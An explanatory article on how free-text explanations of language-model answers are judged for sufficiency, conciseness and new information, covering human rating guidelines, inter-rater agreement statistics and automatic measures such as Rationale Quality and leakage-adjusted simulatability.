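# Judging free-text explanations of language-model answers: sufficiency, conciseness and new information

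## What the three criteria ask of an explanation

A language model that answers a question can also explain in a few sentences why the answer is right. Researchers call this a free-text explanation, a rationale or, when a model explains its own output, a self-explanation. People read these explanations to decide whether to accept an answer, and developers have trained models on them. They are harder to judge than answers because a question may have one correct answer but many acceptable explanations. Attempts to judge them repeatedly use three criteria: sufficiency, conciseness and new information.

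Every judgement involves an input, an answer and an explanation. Suppose Sam comes home with fresh milk, bread and rice. The milk carton is labelled "keep below 5 °C", and the kitchen has a cupboard at room temperature and a refrigerator at 4 °C. The input consists of these facts and the question "Where should the milk go?" The answer is "in the refrigerator". A decent explanation would be "Bacteria in fresh milk multiply quickly at room temperature and slowly at 4 °C." The judge takes the answer as given and assesses only how well the explanation supports it.

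An extractive explanation consists only of words selected from the input, here perhaps "below 5 °C" and "refrigerator at 4 °C". Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, describe such extracts as subsets of the input's tokens (words or pieces of words) that matter to a model's decision. Extracts are convenient to score because a program can delete the selected words, or everything except them, and run the model again. But the new information criterion applies only to free text, because an extract cannot add anything missing from the input, such as a mention of bacteria in the example of Sam's kitchen.

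### Three ways to fail

An explanation is sufficient if it gives enough evidence to support the answer. It is concise if it contains nothing repeated or irrelevant, whatever its length. It offers new information if it contains relevant content that neither the input nor the answer states. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rate the three criteria separately, and the milk question shows why that makes sense.

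| Explanation of "in the refrigerator" | Sufficient | Concise | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasteurisation leaves some bacteria alive in fresh milk. | no | yes | yes |
| Bacteria in fresh milk multiply quickly at room temperature and slowly at 4 °C. Bread goes stale faster in the cold. | yes | no | yes |
| The milk has to stay below 5 °C, and the refrigerator is at 4 °C. | yes | yes | no |

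The pasteurisation sentence is true and relevant, but it gives no reason to choose a cold place over a warm one. The remark about bread is irrelevant to the milk. The last explanation is enough to justify the answer, but it uses only two facts that were already in the question.

That last case is the least clear-cut, because an explanation that copies from the input also fails on conciseness if copying counts as repetition. The rating guidelines of Li and colleagues somewhat support this reading, since they give a bottom grade to text that purely copies or repeats. In their example, a man sells his collector's items at a flea market. They rated the explanation that he was selling because he was moving as new and concise but wrong as evidence. They rated a definition of a flea market followed by the whole question as new and sufficient but redundant. "Because he was selling them" failed on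 all three criteria. None of their seven sample explanations fails on new information alone, probably because this can happen only when the input already contains the evidence, and a commonsense question rarely does.

### Supporting the answer, or accounting for the model

"Sufficient" can mean either that the explanation supports the answer or that it accounts for what the model did.

The second question has a formula. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting words or sentences, and proposed scores for extracts that a model selects. Their sufficiency score is

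sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

where m(x)ⱼ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class j when it reads the full input x, and m(r)ⱼ is the probability that it gives to the same class when it reads only the extract r. If the model is 90% confident on the full text and 85% confident on the extract, the score is 0.05. Low is good: the extract alone nearly reproduces the prediction.

The score doesn't depend on what people think of the evidence, so the results can look odd to them. Carton and colleagues applied a version of it to extracts that people had chosen, reversing the scale so that 1 is best and 0 is worst. In one example, the text describes a man who sits on a couch, and the claim is that he is lying down on it. The human highlights scored 0.002, which Carton and colleagues attributed to the model's failure to learn how "sits" bears on "laying". In another example, an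 empty extract from a harmless Wikipedia comment scored 0.971, because the model predicts "no attack" even when it is given no text. Good evidence can therefore score near zero and no evidence near one, which is a defect only if the score is meant to measure evidence.

Two related terms are plausibility and faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears, or how well it matches human reasoning, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's decision. The sentence about bacteria is plausible. If the model chose "refrigerator" because the word often appears near "milk" in its training text, the sentence is unfaithful, but it is still a good reason to put milk in the refrigerator. The explanation "these two words often occur together" might be faithful in that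 case, even though it is a poor reason for the answer.

Plausibility is close to sufficiency, but a fluent text can convince a reader without giving any evidence. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite findings that people often consider a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

They themselves consider self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because a model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no access to information about how that process ran. They also doubt that ERASER-style deletion tests carry over to large language models, which may still predict a sentiment when the input has no sentiment-bearing words left. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, instead test whether an explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answers to further questions. These are all ways of investigating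 what the model did, whereas sufficiency without further qualification means support for the answer.

### Where the criteria come from

*Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022), a position paper on conversational agents that explain language models, cites ERASER for sufficiency but restates it as whether an explanation communicates enough information to justify a prediction. This version drops ERASER's formula and no longer uses the model to measure sufficiency. The paper pairs sufficiency with conciseness because a listener can take in only so much at once.

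Both they and Li and colleagues draw on Miller (2017) for the idea that explanations should leave things out. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reviews findings from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller reports that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a possibly endless number and treat those as the explanation.

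The causes they pick depend on the listener. In one experiment Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, whom the police had charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who, they were told, already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants chose causes they believed the listener did not know. In psychology, where the idea of new information originated, what counts as new depends on what the particular listener knows. Raters of model explanations apply a less demanding criterion, which counts anything not stated in the input or the answer as new, even a fact that every adult knows.

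Miller also reports evidence that padding does harm. Participants in one study predicted a student's grades from his weekly study hours, either 3 or 31. Their predictions were less extreme when they also received irrelevant facts about him. The effect disappeared in a follow-up study when participants knew the facts were a random selection. People seem to assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something and therefore take it into account.

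The philosopher of language Paul Grice discusses that assumption in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He proposes that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims, two of which concern quantity. The first is to be as informative as the exchange requires, and the second is to be no more informative than required. If a person mending a car needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, "rather than two or six". The first maxim corresponds fairly well to sufficiency and the second to conciseness.

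Grice doubted whether the second maxim was needed. He wrote that saying too much might only waste time, and that where it does mislead, a separate maxim, "Be relevant", may already cover the case. His doubt applies to conciseness too, which bans both irrelevance and repetition, and the case against repetition is weaker. The maxims can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of a speaker who must either say less than the listener wants or say something without enough evidence.

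### Two tasks and their datasets

Most of the experiments use one of two tasks. The first is commonsense question answering, with multiple-choice questions from the CommonsenseQA dataset. Rajani, McCann and colleagues paid online workers to explain the correct answers in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), and called the resulting dataset CoS-E. Workers saw the question, the options and the correct answer, highlighted relevant words in the question, and then wrote a short explanation. One question is why people could not understand a man after he got drunk; the answer is "slurred speech", and the explanation is "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." Only one worker explained each question. The researchers blocked explanations of fewer than four words and deleted those that merely said the answer was the only correct option, but they acknowledge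 that many noisy explanations remained.

In 2021, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues published ECQA, a second set of explanations for the same questions, in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*. They wanted explanations to be comprehensive and coherent, to refute the wrong options, and to be minimal, meaning free of irrelevant or redundant content, especially anything already in the question. For a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be, with the options outside, park, roof, tree and air, the CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA explanation describes a plastic disc designed to skim through the air, then adds that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time and that the remaining places are possible only after play.

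ECQA explanations average 49.5 words and CoS-E explanations 6.8, but three judges who compared the two sets on 100 questions preferred ECQA for minimality and non-redundancy 76% of the time and CoS-E about 5% of the time. This is the best evidence in either dataset that conciseness and brevity are different. It should be discounted somewhat because ECQA's creators ran the comparison, and because the same judges preferred ECQA overall in 92% of cases, so a general liking for it may have influenced their ratings on individual criteria.

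The second task is natural language inference. The input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the answer is one of three labels: entailment (the premise makes the hypothesis true), contradiction (it makes the hypothesis false) or neutral (it does neither). *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human-written explanations to an existing collection of such pairs. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that the training set has about 570,000 problems with one explanation each, while the development and test problems have three each. In one pair, the premise is that a Latin celebration has brought many visitors and performers to a city, and the hypothesis is that the city is completely devoid of people. The label is contradiction, and the human explanation is that a city with so many visitors cannot be devoid of people.

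The premise and hypothesis already contain nearly all the evidence, so it is hard to define what counts as new information. *NILE* (2020), a system trained on e-SNLI, followed Camburu and colleagues in dropping every training example whose explanation contained the entire premise or hypothesis. This removes the most obvious copying, but subtler cases depend on the rater. For a premise about two men in army clothing and the neutral hypothesis that "the man is fat", the guidelines of Li and colleagues count "Neither of the men are described as being fat" as new information, although it only states what the premise leaves out.

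### Putting a number on help

Automatic measures need a figure for how much a text helps someone arrive at the answer, and many take it from probabilities. A model that predicts answers gives each option a probability. The logarithm of that probability, to base 2 and with the minus sign dropped, is the model's surprise in bits if that option turns out to be correct: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter. Entropy, written H, is the surprise to expect on average. Mutual information is the amount by which entropy falls, on average, once one knows something else:

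I(explanation; answer) = H(answer) − H(answer | explanation)

A question with four equally likely options has an entropy of 2 bits. Suppose every explanation points to one option, which is correct 70% of the time, while each of the other three is correct 10% of the time. The surprise is then 0.51 bits when the explanation points to the correct option and 3.32 bits when it does not. The average is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 3.32, or about 1.36 bits, so the mutual information is 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits. This is an average over helpful explanations, which lower the surprise by 1.49 bits, and misleading ones, which raise it by 1.32 bits.

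The probabilities have to come from a particular model. Li and colleagues use GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so their figure reflects a text's usable information, meaning what GPT-2 can get out of it. Another problem is that the explanation "the answer is the refrigerator" removes all the uncertainty about Sam's milk but gives no evidence. Researchers call this answer leakage, and it is also common in explanations written by people. Rajani and colleagues found the correct answer in 58% of the explanations in the first version of CoS-E.

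## Rating explanations by hand

Researchers usually judge an automatic score by how well it matches human ratings, so it matters how people arrive at those ratings. Li and colleagues published their questionnaire and their guidelines for raters in enough detail for someone else to repeat the rating process.

### The questionnaire

A rater sees an input and its answer, followed by seven explanations, six from language-model systems and one from a person. The rater answers five questions about each explanation using drop-down menus.

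| Criterion | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Does it read fluently, without grammatical errors? | ungrammatical; grammatical |
| Factuality | Does it fit common knowledge, the input and answer, and itself? | false or in conflict; unsure; true |
| New information | Does it provide information that the input and answer do not state? | none; introduced |
| Sufficiency | Is it adequate as evidence for why this input has this answer? | explains by copying the input or answer; explains wrongly; sufficiently describes the evidence |
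| Conciseness | Is it free of redundant or irrelevant content? | purely copies or repeats; contains unnecessary information; concise |

Raters have to treat the answer as correct even if they disagree with it. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues used this rule in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) because, in pilot studies, they found it hard not to rate an explanation lower when they disagreed with the answer. Other researchers had avoided the problem by keeping only the cases that the model answered correctly, which may make its explanations look better than they are.

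Raters must judge all seven explanations on one criterion before starting the next one. They must ignore punctuation, capitalisation and any unfinished final sentence. Ignoring the unfinished sentence somewhat favours a model that rambles until its output breaks off, since raters overlook part of the rambling.

Li and colleagues had three people rate 200 inputs from the two tasks. Each input required 35 judgements and took a rater about five minutes, an average of under nine seconds per judgement. At that rate, the whole set takes each person nearly 17 hours.

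The three sufficiency options don't cover every case, and two of them can overlap. None fits the pasteurisation sentence about Sam's milk, which is relevant but too weak. "Explains wrongly" is the closest, although nothing in the sentence is wrong. Two options fit the explanation that only repeats the two temperatures, because it copies the input and also sufficiently describes the evidence.

### The worked examples

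The guidelines include two inputs with ratings already filled in. The first is the flea market example, in which the question is where a man selling his collector's items had bought a lot for the weekend. These are four of the seven explanations, the longer ones in paraphrase:

| Explanation | Factuality | New information | Sufficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was selling his stuff because he was moving. | unsure | introduced | wrong | concise |
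| A flea market is where rare items are sold. (The whole question follows, with the answer filled in.) | true | introduced | sufficient | copies or repeats |
| Because he was selling them. | true | none | copies | copies or repeats |
| A flea market is a street market for second-hand goods. Such markets also sell antiques and collector's goods at reasonable prices. | true | introduced | sufficient | concise |

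The input doesn't mention a move, so the rating is "unsure". Even if the man was moving, that wouldn't explain why he chose a flea market over an auction or an online sale. "Because he was selling them" is true only because it repeats the question, so an explanation can get a high factuality score by copying.

The explanation that repeats the question gets the lowest conciseness grade even though its first sentence is useful. The rater can choose only one option, and none of the options records how much of the text is padding. The last explanation meets every criterion. Its second sentence is needed because it connects flea markets to collector's items.

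The second input is the neutral pair about whether one of two men in army clothing is fat. One man is in a push-up position and the other squats beside him. The explanation "Neither of the men are described as being fat" gets the best rating on all five questions, including the one about new information.

There is a case for that rating, since the premise doesn't state what it leaves out and a reader may not have noticed the omission. But "neutral" already means that the premise doesn't settle the hypothesis, so the explanation comes close to restating the label. Worse, a program could fill in the template "the premise does not say that ..." for every neutral pair without understanding either sentence. If raters count the result as new, the program would get the same new information score as a system that contributes something, such as the fact that soldiers vary in build.

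Li and colleagues are also generous elsewhere in the guidelines. One explanation repeats that the man is wearing an army shirt and is on the ground, and uses this to deny that the label is neutral. They rated it "introduced", although it adds only the false denial.

"New" could mean a fact about the world that the input lacks, an inference drawn from the input, or any sentence that doesn't appear there. The first reading is too strict for natural language inference, where a good explanation often only has to point out how the two sentences relate. The third is too loose to be very useful. Splitting "introduced" into "new fact" and "new inference" would take raters little effort and let later users of the ratings choose between the two stricter readings.

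### Asking in stages

Wiegreffe and colleagues explicitly included inferences by asking raters whether an explanation provided new "facts, information or reasoning". This question was part of a series in which later questions depended on earlier answers.

The rater first sees only the explanation and judges whether it is factual and grammatical. The rater can't change these judgments later. Then the question and answer appear, and the rater decides whether the explanation provides anything new. The rater continues only if it does, and next judges whether the new information is relevant to justifying the answer. If it is, the rater then says whether there is too little information, enough or too much. In a separate round of the study, raters judged whether the explanation was acceptable overall.

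In their example, the question is where a lantern is likely to be if it is not for sale, and the answer is "house". The explanation is that people keep furniture, such as lanterns, at home for use in their daily lives. Raters are expected to judge this explanation generally true, grammatical, new, relevant and sufficient. It counts as new because it introduces the ideas that lanterns are furniture and that people don't usually keep furniture at home to sell it.

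Wiegreffe and colleagues chose this design because earlier studies tended to combine added value, relevance and adequacy into a single rating of "informativeness", which does not show what is wrong with a poorly rated explanation. With separate steps, a researcher can tell an explanation that adds nothing from one that adds something irrelevant.

The drawback is that an explanation can support an answer without adding anything new. If a rater decides that the two temperatures in Sam's kitchen are not new, the rater is never asked about support or amount. Wiegreffe and colleagues seem to have encountered this problem with natural language inference, where they asked about support regardless of the answer on new information. Across the whole study, raters answered the question about new information 3,750 times and the question about amount 1,761 times. The ratings of amount therefore cover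 only explanations that had passed the earlier steps.

The study compared explanations from GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, with the human-written ones in CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct answers and some sample explanations they had written. Three people rated each of 250 explanations per source. The means below are on a scale from −1 (all "no") to 1 (all "yes"), so 0.1 corresponds to about 55% "yes" and 0.6 to about 80%.

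| Source | New information | Supports the answer | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E (people, commonsense) | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| ECQA (people, commonsense) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3, commonsense | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| e-SNLI (people, inference) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3, inference | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

ECQA explanations did best on new information and on support, but raters found GPT-3's commonsense explanations more acceptable. Part of the reason is probably that ECQA explanations spend much of their length refuting the wrong options, which looks like padding to raters who can't see those options. Wiegreffe and colleagues hid them because some commonsense questions have more than one defensible answer. Raters often said that ECQA explanations contained too much information, and Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias against them. ECQA explanations were also much less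 grammatical, scoring 0.1 against 1.0 for GPT-3.

Across all five sources, new information had almost no relation to acceptability. Their Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings match on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.05. Acceptability correlated more strongly with support (0.22) and grammar (0.31). This could mean that people don't mind an explanation that tells them nothing new.

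Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a second model to predict which explanations people would accept, and used it to choose the best of five GPT-3 explanations for each input. For 156 commonsense questions, it chose a different explanation from GPT-3's default. On those questions, the mean score for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7 and acceptability from 0.3 to 0.6, while grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8. The 91 changed inference explanations followed the same pattern, with new information rising from 0.0 to 0.5. They had not trained this filter on new information. Some of the gain may come from avoiding GPT-3's most predictable output, which is likely to be close to the question. Still, acceptability and new information seem to go together among explanations by the same model. It would be a mistake to put much weight on the comparison across sources, which may hide this link because ECQA combines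 a lot of new information with poor grammar and refutations of answer options that were not shown.

### How far the raters agreed

Both groups measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed among the raters and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if they had handed out the same ratings at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A negative value means that the raters disagreed more than chance would predict.

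In Krippendorff's smallest example, Meg and Owen each rate ten items 0 or 1, and they agree on six. Their 20 ratings consist of 14 zeros and six ones. The observed disagreement is 4/10, or 0.40. Two of the 20 ratings drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.44. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.44, or 0.095 if the probability is left unrounded. Agreement on 60% of the items is hardly better than chance here, because two people who mostly answer 0 will often match by chance.

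Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, it can be low when nearly every rating is the same, even if raters almost always agree. Suppose two raters judge 100 explanations and each finds one ungrammatical, but not the same one. They agree on 98 of the 100, yet alpha is slightly below zero because they would be expected to agree about as often by chance. Wiegreffe and colleagues reported an alpha of −0.01 for grammar when raters considered almost all of GPT-3's commonsense explanations grammatical.

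Alpha can also depend on the size of a disagreement. With nominal data, any two different ratings count as equally far apart, while with ordinal or interval data, a 1 and a 3 are further apart than a 1 and a 2. For the same set of ratings, Krippendorff calculates an alpha of 0.743 for nominal data, 0.815 for ordinal and 0.849 for interval. A published alpha is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which type of data it assumes, and Li and colleagues do not state the type.

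They report an average alpha for each system on each task, ranging from 0.363 to 0.668. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, summarise Krippendorff's advice on interpreting alpha: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 allows tentative conclusions, and anything lower indicates poor agreement. By that standard, even the highest average is slightly too low for tentative conclusions. However, the two lowest averages are for the human-written explanations, most of which got top marks. These averages may be low for the same reason as the alpha for GPT-3's grammar, and not because people found the explanations especially hard to rate.

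Averages also hide differences between the criteria. Krippendorff intended alpha for one variable at a time, and Wiegreffe and colleagues give a value for each criterion. For new information, alpha ranges from −0.14 for e-SNLI to 0.42 for CoS-E, and in five of the seven sets of ratings it lies between −0.01 and 0.17. Ratings this noisy can't correlate strongly with anything, which is another reason not to read much into the 0.05.

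Pooling all the ratings before calculating alpha is worse than averaging. For the commonsense explanations that the filter chose, the separate alphas range from 0.11 to 0.30, but the pooled alpha is 0.32, higher than any of them. If raters usually answer "yes" to one question and "no" to another, that shared pattern raises the pooled alpha even if they can't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

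Li and colleagues recruited native English speakers in North America as raters. They showed the raters three rated examples, had them rate five more inputs, and corrected misunderstandings individually. Three people took part in the main study, at $2 per input. The researchers checked every few batches for careless or hurried work and answered questions throughout. If alpha fell below 0.3, they hired new raters to redo the work.

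Wiegreffe and colleagues screened raters with an entrance exam, marked against the researchers' own answers. Of the 17 people who took the first version, the best scored 14 out of 18. The median score, 11, became the pass mark. The researchers also discarded a rater's work if alpha improved substantially without it.

These precautions probably improved the ratings, but they also make alpha higher than it would be for a new group working only from the written guidelines. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, says that raters should work from identical written instructions "and only these", without discussing the task. If raters receive undocumented training or settle doubts by consensus, others can't reproduce their agreement. Removing people who disagree has a similar effect, and redoing anything below 0.3 ensures that no lower value is published. Li and colleagues themselves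 warn that other researchers may struggle to reproduce human evaluations. Writing every clarification into the guidelines would help.

What can one conclude from an alpha between 0.36 and 0.67? A single person's rating of a single explanation is not worth much. An average over several people is better, as Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out. When they had 13 people rate the similarity of word pairs, and then repeated the exercise with new raters, the reliability of individual ratings was 0.574 and that of the 13-person averages was 0.940. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the gain:

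reliability of an average of k ratings = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where r is the reliability of one rating. For three raters, 0.363 becomes 0.63 and 0.668 becomes 0.86. The formula strictly applies to a related measure, the intraclass correlation, so these figures are rough. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both kinds of reliability, since the first describes the rating process and the second the data that people actually use.

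Comparisons between systems are safer still, because random errors tend to cancel out over many inputs. A large gap between two systems' averages can be real even when raters often disagree about individual explanations, but a small gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all the raters share. If all the raters learn from the guidelines to count "neither of the men are described as being fat" as new information, agreement will be high and the scores for new information will be inflated.

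### What a rater's manual has to settle

The order of the questions determines which explanations get a full assessment. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) tested a manual of yes/no questions on a dataset of 26,000 explanations by people and by six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rater stops at the first stage that an explanation fails. Conciseness belongs to the first stage and evidence and its plausibility to the second, so an explanation with excellent evidence and one superfluous sentence would fail before anyone assessed the evidence. They found that poor explanations by language models failed mainly on conciseness, and only rarely on word choice or cohesion. Stopping early may be fine for an overall verdict of good or bad, but anyone who wants to study sufficiency and conciseness separately should ask about both every time.

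The scale needs a stated number for each option. Li and colleagues report a mean of 2.88 for new information in ECQA's human-written explanations, although the question has only two options. Their scores run from 1 to 3, so "introduced" presumably counts as 3, but "none" could count as 1 or 2, which would make either 94% or 88% of the ratings "introduced". The 94% figure is more likely because grammar also has two options and one system averages 1.95 on it, which is possible only if the lower option counts as 1. Sufficiency is harder to interpret. If its options count as 1, 2 and 3 in the order listed, a wrong explanation scores higher than one that copies the question, and a mean of 2 could come from all wrong explanations or from an even mixture of copies and good ones. Reporting the percentage for each option would avoid these problems.

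More points on the scale don't necessarily help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses scores from 1 to 7 with descriptions for 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, so a 3 or a 5 falls under two descriptions. Combining several raters' answers also requires a rule. In the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, all three raters accepted 46% of GPT-3's default commonsense explanations, but at least two accepted 78%.

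A manual should also specify who the explanation is for. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues have evaluators fix the task, the audience and the goal before they start, and their own audience is researchers in language processing. The fact that bacteria multiply quickly in warm milk may be new to a child but not to a food scientist. Defining new information as "not stated in the input" avoids this problem, but sufficiency still depends on what the reader can fill in. The manual also has to specify what the reader can see, because hiding the options put ECQA at a disadvantage.

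The remaining problem is how to score false statements. Li and colleagues have a separate question for factuality, but their conciseness question also counts hallucination (made-up content) as irrelevant information, so one false sentence can lose marks twice. They don't apply this consistently, because their guidelines rate "A man can be on the ground and squat simultaneously" as false and wrong, but also as new and concise. The non-redundancy item in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* penalises repetition, violations of common sense and anything that doesn't appear in the input. The sentence about bacteria would lose marks on this item because it adds something that isn't in the input, which is also why it earns credit as new information. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, rate conciseness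 and hallucination separately for explanations of image labels, which seems better.

Even with separate questions, raters need to know whether an explanation's truth should affect its scores on the other criteria. "Fresh milk turns to stone above 5 °C" is concise and adds information that is not in the question or the answer. If it were true, it would also be a strong reason to keep milk in the refrigerator. A manual can instruct raters to judge support as if the statement were true and mark the error under factuality, or it can require true evidence for sufficiency. In the second case, the sufficiency score partly measures factual knowledge, so a system can raise it just by making fewer factual errors.

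## Measuring whether an explanation supports the answer

Rating by hand is slow, so researchers often estimate sufficiency with a second language model, the scorer. The scorer answers the question once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation supports the answer, the scorer should assign that answer a higher probability the second time.

### The test with and without the explanation

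*The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation* (Zahedzadeh and Bahrak, 2026) applies the test to multiple-choice science questions. The prompt contains the question, the explanation and the options, and ends with "The answer is". The scorer gives each option a probability as the continuation, and a program rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the question about Sam's milk has four options. Without the explanation, the scorer might give "refrigerator" a probability of 0.20, "cupboard" 0.15, "windowsill" 0.10 and "oven" 0.05, with the rest going to words that aren't options. Dividing each figure by their sum, 0.50, gives "refrigerator" 40%. After the program inserts the sentence about bacteria, the four figures become 0.48, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Their sum is now 0.60, so "refrigerator" gets 80%. The explanation has raised the answer's probability by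 40 percentage points, or 1 bit, since doubling a probability removes one bit of surprise.

The 80% probability with the explanation means little unless it is compared with the 40% without it. A larger scorer that can already predict where milk belongs might give "refrigerator" 96% without the explanation and 97% with it. The 97% alone would make the explanation look better than before, although it added only one percentage point. An irrelevant explanation such as "Milk is white" would score about as high.

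Real scoring models can answer many of the questions without an explanation. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak use Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from 2025, which gives the correct answer an average probability of 80.71% on the English questions and 72.82% on a Persian translation when it sees no explanation. They report these baselines but define sufficiency as the probability with the explanation, without subtracting the baseline. A sufficiency of 85% would therefore mean a gain of about 4 points in English and 12 in Persian.

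The Persian baseline of 72.82% is also hard to reconcile with the scorer's accuracy of 47.85%. When the scorer gives a wrong option the highest probability, the correct option can have at most 50%, so the average probability of the correct option can't exceed 0.4785 + 0.5215 × 0.5, or 73.9%. To reach 72.82%, the scorer would have to give the correct option almost 100% whenever its top choice was right and almost 50% whenever it was wrong. More likely, the accuracy and the average come from different calculations.

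The baseline matters less if one scorer compares several explanations of the same answer to the same question, because the baseline is then the same for all of them and can't change their order. That may be why *GeneralThinker* (2026), a method for training models to reason, leaves it out. *GeneralThinker* rewards a model according to how probable the reference answer is after the model's reasoning. But the model in training is also the scorer, and training may raise the probability it assigns to the reference answers, and therefore the reward, even if the reasoning stays the same. *RLPR* (2025), a similar method, subtracts the probability the model assigns to the reference answer without any reasoning, then limits the result to between 0 and 1.

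Subtracting the baseline doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the gain, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods. Any extra text might change a scorer's behaviour, so a careful test also includes text that explains nothing. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) replaced a model's written reasoning with Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic, and accuracy hardly rose above the baseline.

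A high baseline also limits how much reasoning can raise accuracy. On medical exam questions, Wang and Wei found that reasoning raised accuracy from 50.1% to 91.5% for one pairing of writer and scorer, and from 86.4% to 93.1% for another. The second gain is only 6.7 points, but the largest possible gain was 13.6. Reporting accuracy both with and without the reasoning lets readers take this into account.

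### Two measures based on accuracy

Two older measures count correct predictions and ignore probabilities. They would show no change in the example about Sam's milk, because "refrigerator" was the scorer's first choice both times. This matters less over thousands of questions, since some explanations will change the scorer's answer from wrong to right.

The simpler measure is Rationale Quality, which Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, define as

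Rationale Quality = accuracy(input and explanation) − accuracy(input alone)

where accuracy is the share of questions for which the scorer predicts the correct answer. They trained two copies of T5-Base, a model with 220 million parameters, one with human-written explanations in its input and one without. On the first version of CoS-E, the human explanations raised accuracy from 69.16% to 90.42%, a score of 21.26 points.

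| Who wrote the explanations | e-SNLI | CoS-E, first version | CoS-E, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.77 | 21.26 | 19.09 |
| A model that also gave an answer | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |
| A model trained only to explain | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |

The models' explanations made the scorer less accurate. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports a similar result, in which generated explanations reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 43.9%. These explanations may be bad, but Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith acknowledge that wrong answers can also lower the score. If a model wrongly answers that the milk belongs in the cupboard and its explanation supports that answer well, the explanation steers the scorer away from the correct answer and Rationale Quality falls.

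Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, avoid this by asking the scorer to predict the answer that the explainer actually gave. Their measure, LAS for short, also deals with answer leakage. For each explanation, they first check whether the scorer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the input. If it can, the explanation counts as leaking. They then average the two groups separately:

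effect = correct(input and explanation) − correct(input alone)

LAS₀ = average effect of the non-leaking explanations

LAS₁ = average effect of the leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Here "correct" is 1 if the scorer predicts the explainer's answer and 0 otherwise, so an effect is 1, 0 or −1. Hase and colleagues give examples in which both T5-Base and a person acted as scorer. These are four of them, some in paraphrase:

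| Answer and explanation | T5: leaks? | T5: effect | Person: leaks? | Person: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathon runners who push too hard are prone to *exhaustion*: running too hard is likely to exhaust you. | yes | 1 | yes | 1 |
| John found his old hose in the *garage*: old hoses are found only in garages. | yes | 1 | yes | 0 |
| The place likely to have more than just a kosher restaurant is *New York City*: "kosher restaurant is not in new york city." | yes | 0 | no | 0 |
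| People buy more in an *economic boom*: "being able to use." | no | −1 | no | −1 |

With T5 as the scorer, the three leaking explanations have an average effect of 0.67 and the only non-leaking one has an effect of −1, so LAS is −0.17. A plain average of the four effects would be 0.25. With the person as the scorer, each group has two explanations, and the group averages are 0.5 and −0.5, so LAS is 0.

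Hase and colleagues found that human explanations scored 14.73 points on commonsense questions and 4.31 on natural language inference. Their best system, which writes an explanation for every option before choosing one, scored 10.32 and 6.74, which they consider roughly human-level. Systems that explained a particular answer did better than similar systems that wrote the explanation from the input alone. One of the input-only systems had the lowest score, −15.83, mostly because the explanations that didn't give away its answer misled the scorer.

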